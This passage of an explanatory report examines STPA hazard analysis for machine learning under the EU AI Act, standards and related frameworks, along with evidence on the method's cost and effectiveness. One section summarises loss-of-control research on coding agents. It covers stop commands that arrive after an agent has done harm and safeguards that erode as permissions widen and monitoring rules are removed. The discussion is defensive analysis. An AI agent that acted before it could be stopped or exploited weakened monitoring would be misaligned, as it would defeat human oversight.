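| Selecting and processing data | Manage the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and updating, and examine the data for bias | Article 10(2) |
| Success metrics | Define metrics and thresholds before testing, and explain why the metrics suit the system | Article 9(8), Annex IV(4) |
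| Monitoring | Evaluate further risks using data gathered after release | Article 9(2)(c) |

### Risk management and testing

Under Article 9, a provider must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Fundamental rights include equality and privacy, so discrimination counts as a risk even if the system works as intended. Some losses from the STPA case studies, such as reduced creativity or damage to a company's reputation, would usually not count.

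The Act does not specify a hazard analysis method, so a provider may use STPA, FMEA or something else. STPA would not be enough on its own, because Article 9 also requires the provider to estimate and evaluate risks. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". A team using STPA would have to add an estimate of probability and a limit for acceptable risk.

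Article 9 also sets an order for dealing with risks. Providers must first eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible. They then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A facial recognition company therefore could not rely on a manual's warning about false matches that a feasible software change would prevent.

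The duty in Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This limit resembles the system boundary in STPA, but it may exclude serious problems. For example, the provider of a drug score might argue that Article 9 does not cover a clinic's lack of treatment places, although the provider could still warn clinics without places not to use the score.

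The wording on misuse is inconsistent. One paragraph requires the provider to evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse, but the next step mentions measures only against risks from the intended use. A later paragraph refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated. A careful provider would follow the broader wording, especially where misuse is easy to foresee, as when an investigator might loosen a match threshold.

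Testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. This legally requires what was voluntary in the company release decisions. It also partly addresses the problem of teams choosing a threshold after seeing the results, but a team could still run an informal test, set a threshold that the system had just passed, and then run the official test. Annex IV requires dated and signed test reports, which would help an inspector notice this if the team had kept a record of the informal test.

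The Act doesn't specify any metric or number, but Annex IV requires the provider to document the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and to report accuracy for the specific groups on which the system will be used. A provider that measured only average accuracy would have incomplete documentation. The Act has no similar requirement to measure whether people feel they are living under surveillance.

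### What the data are supposed to measure

Article 10 comes closest to regulating the choice of a target variable. It requires data governance practices to cover "the relevant design choices" and the assumptions behind the data, particularly about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer using cost as a proxy for health need, for example, would have to write down the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

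Article 10 does not expressly require anyone to test a documented assumption. It does require data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete, but cost records could meet most of these criteria and still be a poor measure of need. An authority's best argument against such records would be that they are not relevant "in view of the intended purpose". No court has ruled on that argument, because the duty does not yet apply.

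The Article requires providers to look for biases that could affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This would cover a police database that grows because earlier matches led to more arrests and booking photographs.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties but left most of their content unchanged. The official text on EUR-Lex contains no change to Article 9 or to the list of data practices in Article 10. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

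*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the lawmakers' reasons. The technical standards and the national authorities that had to enforce the rules were both late. Without them, companies would have faced higher costs and been less sure how to comply.

The new dates also affect which systems the rules cover. A system put on the market before the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool that was put on the market in November 2027 with a badly chosen target. Replacing the target would probably count as a significant change and make all the duties apply at once, so the exemption gives a provider some reason to leave a known mistake uncorrected.

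To check whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group, a provider has to know which people belong to that group, but EU law restricts the use of such data. Article 10 used to contain an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The exception applies only if using the data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so a team that wants to check again a year later may have to collect it again.

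The rules may narrow further for regulated products. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, and it may then limit duties such as those in Articles 9 and 10. Machinery has already moved to a separate regime.

### The state of the European standards

Providers can comply by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard written to support a particular EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers.

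CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the standards for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first, on quality management, in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it takes effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, but the standard closest to hazard analysis is still a draft.

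CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft sent to national members in May, has a clause on identifying "hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations" and an annex with examples. A team using STPA would have to translate its terms into the draft's. The draft treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. It covers people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but counts damage to property or the environment only when that damage can affect one of these. According to its introduction, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems.

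The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the acceptable levels unspecified, like the "TBD" in an STPA constraint. Two companies could both follow the standard even if one accepted ten times as many false matches as the other. Companies need some freedom because an acceptable error rate for sorting job applications may be far too high for detecting sepsis, but the company that sets the limit also pays to meet it.

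A separate standard on data is in preparation. It will cover design choices, data collection and preparation, and ways to measure qualities such as representativeness and completeness, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project description from the German standards body. Whether it helps with choosing a target will depend mostly on how the final text treats relevance.

A temporary measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) also lets an AI standard skip its final vote if national members support the draft. The committee then deals with their comments in the next version. If the risk management draft skips its vote, a hospital or civil rights group that finds a weakness in it may have to wait until the second edition for a correction.

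### Who checks the provider's work

For most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the European Commission's *Article 43* has the provider assess its own compliance through a procedure called internal control, with no outside assessor. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) lists the steps: the provider checks its documentation against the requirements and verifies that its development process matches that documentation. A team that wrongly believes its proxy is sound can complete every step in good faith, because the people checking that assumption are likely to share it.

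Biometric systems such as facial recognition get more outside scrutiny. A provider may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, an independent body must assess its quality management and documentation. If the system is intended for the police, the public authority that supervises the market does this assessment instead. Once the standards are complete, some providers will be able to stop using outside assessors, which makes the quality of the standards more important.

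Authorities can also investigate after release. The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain a provider's documentation through the market authority when they need it for their work. In STPA terms, the documentation is feedback and the public body is a controller. But the public body must suspect a problem before it asks for the documentation, and rejected job applicants rarely learn that a badly chosen target was the reason.

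### Guidance outside the AI Act

In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers many of the same decisions. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* compares the framework, which is voluntary, with the EU's binding duties. Two of the framework's four functions, Map and Measure, concern decisions that a development team makes early.

Under NIST's Map function, an organisation documents the system's purpose, the setting in which people will use it, and its possible effects on them. It also considers whether the data are suitable and whether they capture the intended concept, a question that applies directly to a target variable. NIST expects this work to inform an initial decision on whether to build the system.

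Under Measure, the organisation selects metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents any risks it will not or cannot measure. This is a useful addition to the AI Act's rules on metrics because a team that can't measure fear of surveillance, for example, would at least have to document that.

Engineers of physical systems have more detailed guidance, such as AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It starts from the safety requirements that a hazard analysis has produced for the whole system. Engineers work out what the machine learning component must do to meet those requirements, then what the data must contain, and they build an assurance argument from the evidence.

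As an invented example, take a car that must stop for pedestrians while travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If v is its speed, a its deceleration and t the time the system needs to react, the stopping distance is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road, the stopping distance is about 21 metres. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², it is about 31 metres. The model must therefore recognise pedestrians at least 31 metres away in the rain, and the training and test data need enough pictures of people at that distance in wet weather. A team that collected rainy pictures without considering distance could lack these pictures even if its dataset were large and varied.

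AMLAS describes four qualities for the data: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The engineers judge each against the safety requirements, so "complete" data covers the conditions in which the car has to stop. Under AMLAS, the developers also have no access to the data for final verification, so they cannot adjust the model to pass.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, similarly derives requirements for the AI component and its data from the behaviour of the vehicle. It covers harm from inadequate outputs as well as from faults. The guidance differs from the AI Act in what counts as harm and who has to be satisfied.

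| | Names a hazard analysis method? | Do social harms count? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, if they affect health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider, or an outside body for some biometric systems and products |
| NIST framework | No | Yes, including harm to communities and society | Nobody, unless a contract or another law requires it |
| AMLAS | No, it takes the results of an earlier analysis | Only if they are also safety hazards | Whoever reviews the safety case |
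| ISO/PAS 8800 | It relies on the vehicle hazard analysis in related standards | Only if they are also safety hazards | The manufacturer, or an assessor it appoints |

A model in a car that often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs would count under all four, because the car could hit them. A recruitment tool that ranks wheelchair users too low would count only under the first two.

### Recording the choice of a target variable

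Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, which would be a high-risk use under Annex III of the EU AI Act. The company wants to find people who will do the job well, but managers' ratings exist for only 60% of past employees, so the team trains the model to predict whether a person will stay for a year. The figures in this example are invented. The company would have to record roughly the following.

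| Provision | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, Annex IV(1) | Rank applicants so that recruiters interview those likely to do the job well |
| Origin of the data, Article 10(2)(b) | Payroll records, which the employer collected to pay its staff |
| Assumption, Article 10(2)(d) | People who stay for a year do the job well |
| Design choice and rationale, Annex IV(2) | The model predicts staying, because too many ratings are missing |
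| Possible bias, Article 10(2)(f) | Staff from ethnic group B leave more often than staff from group A |
| Metric and threshold, Article 9(8) | Of applicants who pass a practical test, the shares ranked in the top half differ by at most 5 percentage points between groups |

The entry on bias should lead the team to ask why group B leaves more often. Suppose 80% of day-shift workers stay for a year but only 50% of night-shift workers do, whichever group they belong to. The employer gave day shifts to 80% of group A and 30% of group B. Then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of group A stay, compared with 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59% of group B. A model trained on these records would tend to rank group B lower because of the employer's shift assignments.

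STPA would also record the context of a decision, which the Act's list of records does not specifically require. An analyst could write, "When the employer gives group B more night shifts, the development team trains the ranking to predict who will stay, which leads recruiters to pass over suitable applicants." The constraint would then require the team to separate the effect of night shifts from the prediction or choose another target.

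Testing against the threshold also requires enough people. If about half of each group ranks in the top half, a test with 100 suitable applicants from each group has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to show that the difference is within 5. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 suitable applicants from each group. The company would also need to know their ethnicity, so the conditions of Article 4a would apply.

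Annex IV requires the company to explain its key design choices but does not expressly require it to list the targets it rejected. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, which the European Commission has yet to produce. A developer should record the rejected targets anyway. If managers' ratings later become available for most employees, the reason for predicting who stays will no longer hold, and whoever maintains the tool will need to know that.

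## How well the method works and what it costs

The AI Act lets providers choose their hazard analysis method, so a company considering STPA has to judge whether the results justify the effort. Supporters of STPA make three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Analysts can use STPA to list social and ethical hazards | Case studies |
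| Analysts find more hazards, or more important ones, than with other methods | Comparisons on the same system |
| People suffer less harm because a team used STPA | Records of what happened to products developed with and without it |

### Whether analysts can list social and ethical hazards

Case studies show that hazard analysis can identify potential harms. The hazards that Jatho and colleagues listed include doctors abandoning patients and facial recognition performing worse for some demographic groups. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies a modified version of STPA, with help from a language model, to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The hazards it lists include recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas and giving users no way to withdraw consent to the use of their data.

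Listing such hazards is fairly easy, though, because the analysts first list the losses that could result. A team that lists unequal care as a loss will almost certainly list a hazard that concerns unequal care. It is harder to find a problem that nobody has pointed out, and the case studies contain little evidence that analysts did so. Jatho and colleagues admit that others had already found the drug score's mismatched target, and they call the facial recognition problems they highlight "well known". The best candidate for a new discovery is the language filter that removes new words from training data, but it remains a prediction, and the analysts also found it with FMEA.

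The studies are also not fully independent. Rismani worked on the 2022 paper about the drug score before leading the text-to-image study and PHASE. Hong and colleagues belong to a different group, but they wrote their paper to argue for hazard analysis. In each study, people who favoured the method chose the system, analysed it and judged the result.

A stricter test would use systems whose harms became public only after release. Researchers would give the pre-release documents to analysts who had never heard of the case, have them apply STPA, and count how many of the later harms they anticipated. A second group would also need to work from the same documents without STPA, since careful people might anticipate the same harms in an afternoon of discussion.

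### Comparisons with FMEA and fault trees

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to the software of a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They randomly assigned the students, who had some experience with software in such devices, to three groups of seven and gave them step-by-step instructions. The experiment used paper templates so that the quality of a software tool could not influence the results.

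| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How applicable, understandable and easy to use the students found each method | No statistically significant difference |
| Number of different software safety requirements | Highest with STPA |
| Time needed | STPA took inexperienced analysts longer |

The result supports only part of Leveson's claim that analysts using STPA find more than those using older methods, and at much lower cost. The students identified more requirements but needed more time. Experienced analysts might be faster, but an experiment with students can't show that. A method that takes longer can still be efficient if the analyst finds enough additional requirements. As a hypothetical example, 30 requirements in two hours is a better rate than 12 in one hour.

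Counting requirements doesn't show which ones matter. Ten minor requirements for a door sensor would count for more than one that stops the doors from opening between stations. A longer list might also omit something in a shorter one, so the experiment doesn't confirm Leveson's claim that STPA analysts find everything the older methods reveal. 21 students are also too few to conclude that the three methods are equally easy to use.

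Brakes and train doors also have settled purposes and obvious physical dangers. The students did not have to decide what a model should predict or whose losses to count, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether STPA would help with those decisions.

The text-to-image study is closer to machine learning but is a weaker comparison because the same person led both analyses. Across its three stages, the study identified a total of 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA. The lists differed in content, as only the STPA list included one team giving its requirements to another too late.

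Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier comparison in which Leveson and others analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes with STPA and with the aviation industry's standard process. The STPA analysis included hazards that the standard process omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. This fits the text-to-image result, but the comparison was not independent because Leveson developed STPA.

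### Frontier AI and a different kind of comparison

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended STPA to frontier AI and the risk that people become unable to direct or stop it. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help analysts find causes of lost control, but they say there can be no evidence yet on whether their framework suits artificial general intelligence. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents used inside an AI company. They identified the danger that a command to stop an agent comes after it has done harm.

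One of the other methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to analyze how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause trouble even when every control works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues used it to describe how safeguards could weaken over months. Staff grant one exception after another to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while reviewers have more code to check in the same amount of time. Each adjustment makes sense alone, but together they let the same mistake pass every check.

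Analysts using STPA could record this too, since the handbook includes controls that become unsuitable as conditions change. But they would have to think of it themselves, whereas FRAM directs their attention to it. Comparing STPA with FMEA alone can therefore make STPA look more complete than it is.

### Whether using STPA reduces harm

None of the case studies or comparisons described here measured whether people suffered less harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, write that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as medical devices and aerospace. But they note that regulation and organisations changed when the medical device and car industries adopted it, so it's hard to separate the effect of the analysis from that of those changes. Their statement also covers safety engineering as a whole, which dates from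 around the Second World War, while Leveson began developing STPA only in 2004.

A team can find most of a system's serious hazards and still control few of them. Suppose analysts identify 80% of the serious hazards, the team acts on half of those, and its changes work half the time. The team then controls 20% of the serious hazards (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Identifying every serious hazard would raise this to only 25% if nothing else improved.

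A direct test would have to be large because serious incidents are fairly rare. If p₁ is the share of products that cause a serious incident without STPA and p₂ is the share with it, the number of products needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If STPA halved the share from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller study could measure how many serious hazards each team corrects before release, as judged by reviewers who don't know which method the team used. That would show whether teams act on the analysis, but not whether their corrections protect anyone.

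### What practitioners thought of the methods

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers.

The interviewees had no shared definition of social and ethical risk. One manager said that sociologists thought in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. Interviewees usually started by listing possible harms from published research and group discussion, often with less time to read than they wanted. Engineers then tested the model, choosing different tests for each project, and managers reviewed how the product team worked. Four of the six companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes. After release, interviewees had no rigorous way to discover harm unless users, journalists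 or outside auditors reported it.

Rismani and colleagues spent about five minutes explaining each method to interviewees, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. They then discussed each method with them for ten minutes, alternating which one came first. Interviewees strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to their work. They were more familiar with FMEA but thought it did little to help them consider how people and the system affect each other. They liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and what they value, and several found its categories of unsafe control action useful. Interviewees also expected STPA to require more training and more cooperation between teams.

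The main obstacles were mostly organizational. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, so a risk assessment that delayed either was unwelcome. The people who found a problem often lacked the authority to fix it. One researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, and STPA's second step requires something close to that. A product manager described both methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Interviewees wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would consider adopting it.

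These were first impressions from people without safety engineering expertise, and nobody tried either method on a live project. Two engineers can't represent the people who would have to supply much of the technical detail. Jatho and Kroll, who had applied STPA to the drug score and facial recognition, were also on the interview team, although the published criticisms suggest that participants felt free to object. Rismani and colleagues cite a less favourable earlier study with eight participants, from which Martelaro and others concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems.

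### How long an analysis takes

In the text-to-image study, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one stage of development. At that rate, two methods at three stages would have taken 60 to 72 hours. This total excludes three 90-minute workshop sessions with artists, eight one-hour interviews with people who built or evaluated the models, and the time three colleagues spent commenting on drafts.

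Rismani and colleagues also kept the analyses small. At the data stage, they examined four of the six control actions in their diagram. A company would save some time because its staff already know how the product works. But if five people did the analysis together in meetings of the same total length, each method would take 50 to 60 hours of staff time per stage.

Learning the method takes time too. Jatho and colleagues had an experienced STPA analyst on both teams, but the other members still read Leveson's textbook, studied the handbook and watched training videos. They warn that a team can spend considerable time deciding how abstract its hazards and control loops should be. They don't report how many hours either study took.

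Sixty hours of analysis is reasonable before training a model that would cost millions to retrain, but it is a lot for a small team that changes its target variable every month. Such a team could first analyze only the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as which personal data to collect, and examine the others once the plan has settled.

### How much the results depend on the analyst

Jatho and colleagues gave different answers in two analyses about whether it is hazardous not to define the problem, although four people worked on both. They marked this omission "N/A" in the table for the drug score, but in the table for facial recognition they called it hazardous and linked it to five hazards, including investigators' unjustified confidence and unequal performance across demographic groups.

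The wording may explain the difference. Every project has some problem definition, even an unspoken one, so literally no team omits it. The facial recognition entry describes a team that doesn't begin by defining the problem clearly, which happens often. Both readings are reasonable, but only the facial recognition table would lead a developer to require a written problem definition before work starts.

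Jatho and colleagues call their approach "repeatable", but they analysed each system only once, and they concede that the results depend heavily on the experts involved. Testing repeatability would require separate teams to analyse the same system without seeing each other's work.

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts using the same sources would probably draw a different diagram and list different hazards, but they say this is normal for qualitative safety methods, which open analysts' judgements to inspection rather than eliminating them. This is an advantage over an undocumented discussion because a critic can point to a missing hazard or a wrong arrow. However, it helps only if someone with different knowledge reads the analysis, and a company may not want to show it to outsiders.

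Disagreement between teams can also help to estimate what both have missed. If one team finds n₁ hazards, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 60. Together they have found 42, so about 18 remain. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious ones, which makes m larger and the estimate too low. The teams have therefore probably missed more than 18 hazards.

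In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Rainer and Menon (2025) say that hazards such as "cultural flattening" and people treating a machine as if it were human are typically harder to identify than unfairness, which is already discussed in standards. They argue that finding these harder hazards requires creativity and collaboration, and propose structured group discussions based on HAZOP.

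### Deciding what to fix first

STPA analysts don't estimate how likely a hazard is, so a busy team can't tell from their list where to start. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their hazards unranked. They argue that likelihoods estimated from public documents would give a false impression of precision, and that a developer with incident records and monitoring data should set the priorities. This is a good reason for outsiders not to estimate likelihoods, but it is less helpful to a developer whose product is new and has no incident records.

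One person whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that a risk might be 10% likely or 90% likely and nobody could tell. A team can still make some decisions with so little information. Suppose a biased ranking has somewhere between a 10% and a 90% chance of harming 1,000 job applicants, and a data leak has a 50% chance of harming 300 applicants equally badly. The leak would harm 150 people on average (0.5 × 300). The ranking is the greater risk if its probability exceeds 15% (150 / 1,000), so the team only has to judge whether it does, which is easier than estimating the probability itself.

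The method works only when people can compare the harms. If one applicant loses a job and another's medical history leaks, the team can't tell which harm is worse from how likely each one is, so it will have to ask the people affected.

### People as parts of a control loop

An ethicist in the interviews objected that a control diagram replaces social life with simplified stand-ins that are bound to be insufficient. A patient might stop telling her doctor how much pain she is in because a pharmacist once treated her as an addict. A control diagram would show her silence as missing feedback to the doctor. An analyst might then require a pain questionnaire at every visit, which would do nothing about her humiliation and might make her trust the doctor even less.

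Leveson and Thomas would reply that control in STPA includes culture and that the people in the diagram needn't obey. STPA therefore allows an analyst to list the loss of trust and examine how the pharmacist behaves. But the diagram doesn't prompt this analysis, and an engineer who has never been refused a prescription may be satisfied with the questionnaire. The ethicist advised using such methods together with people who understand the methods' limits.

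Other interviewees did not know where to draw the boundary for harm to the environment, or how to analyse a language model that has no single intended use. A team can analyse each important use separately, but five uses at 10 to 12 hours each would take 50 to 60 hours, and customers would still find other uses.

Rismani and colleagues also say that neither STPA nor FMEA can determine whether a technology is good for society. Their example is software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make the software slightly safer, but would not address the objection that nobody should automate this judgement. Analysts could include the decision to build the software in their analysis. Whether wrongful classification is bad enough to abandon the product would still be a moral and political question, and the people affected may answer it differently from the company.

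### Using language models to reduce the work

Hong and colleagues argue that language models could make hazard analysis affordable for ordinary software. For their trail chatbot, they asked GPT-4o to suggest stakeholders, the losses each might suffer and the hazards behind those losses. They ended up with 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

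Reading the output takes longer than producing it. At one minute per hazard, a person would need about 19 hours to read 1,159 hazards, longer than the 10 to 12 hours that the lead researcher in the text-to-image study spent applying one method to one stage. Hong and colleagues reduced the list to 50 by having the model merge similar entries while a person checked how broad the merged hazards became. The model then proposed 10 to 15 controls for each hazard it was given, so all 50 would produce 500 to 750 proposals.

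Some of the 50 hazards are missing features, such as the lack of a central dashboard, which the STPA handbook would treat as missing feedback. Hong and colleagues designed controls for three hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the inability to withdraw consent. They designed none for the hazard most likely to kill somebody, which includes recommending trails in dangerous conditions. They meant only to illustrate the process, but the example shows how easily a dangerous entry can be overlooked among dozens of lesser ones.

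The later steps produced a more useful result. The first plan for the dashboard relied on an operator to watch it but did not require anyone to check that the operator did so or responded to what it showed. Hong and colleagues added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms and a monthly check with the operator. They did not compare the model's suggestions with an expert's analysis, and they warn that developers may rely on the model too much or analyze more superficially with its help.

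*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a free tool on real STPA models that engineers and researchers had built. The paper reports that language models completed STPA tasks with "a high degree of accuracy". Such tests can show that a tool handles routine work well, but if they score the tool against the existing analysis, it gets no credit for finding a hazard that the engineers missed.

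In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. A language model must fill each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents accidental blanks like those in the facial recognition tables, though a filled entry can still leave out the context that makes an action dangerous. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

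The main findings are about the tool's consistency and behaviour, not its agreement with experts. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 rules for the tool, such as making constraints measurable and not inventing safety standards. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest had no effect. A tool that follows the rules will mislead its users less often, but it may still overlook an important hazard.

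The choice of language model also affected the results. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models arrived at all eight of the principles that Tetteh and colleagues had derived for governing such tools, and a weaker pair arrived at three. In an early experiment, a more detailed set of rules also seemed to lead the tool to all eight, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with settings that removed random variation. A company that runs such a tool only once may therefore mistake a lucky result for a thorough analysis.

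Running several models and comparing their lists might seem to solve this, but a computer has trouble recognising when two entries mean the same thing. Tetteh and colleagues first compared identifiers, and the tool reported total disagreement when models had merely given the same controller different names. They then compared words. If A and B are the sets of words in two entries, ignoring common words such as "the", their similarity is

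J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The tool scores two entries by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, and treats a score above 0.4 as a possible match. "Team omits fairness metrics" and "developers never measure bias" mean much the same but score 0 because they share no words. "Team omits fairness metrics" and "team publishes fairness metrics" describe opposite actions but score 0.6 because they share three of five words.

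Comparing meanings instead of words raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. Tetteh and colleagues treat the higher rate as an upper limit. The match rate depends so much on how the software counts agreement that a team should not delete a hazard just because only one model listed it.
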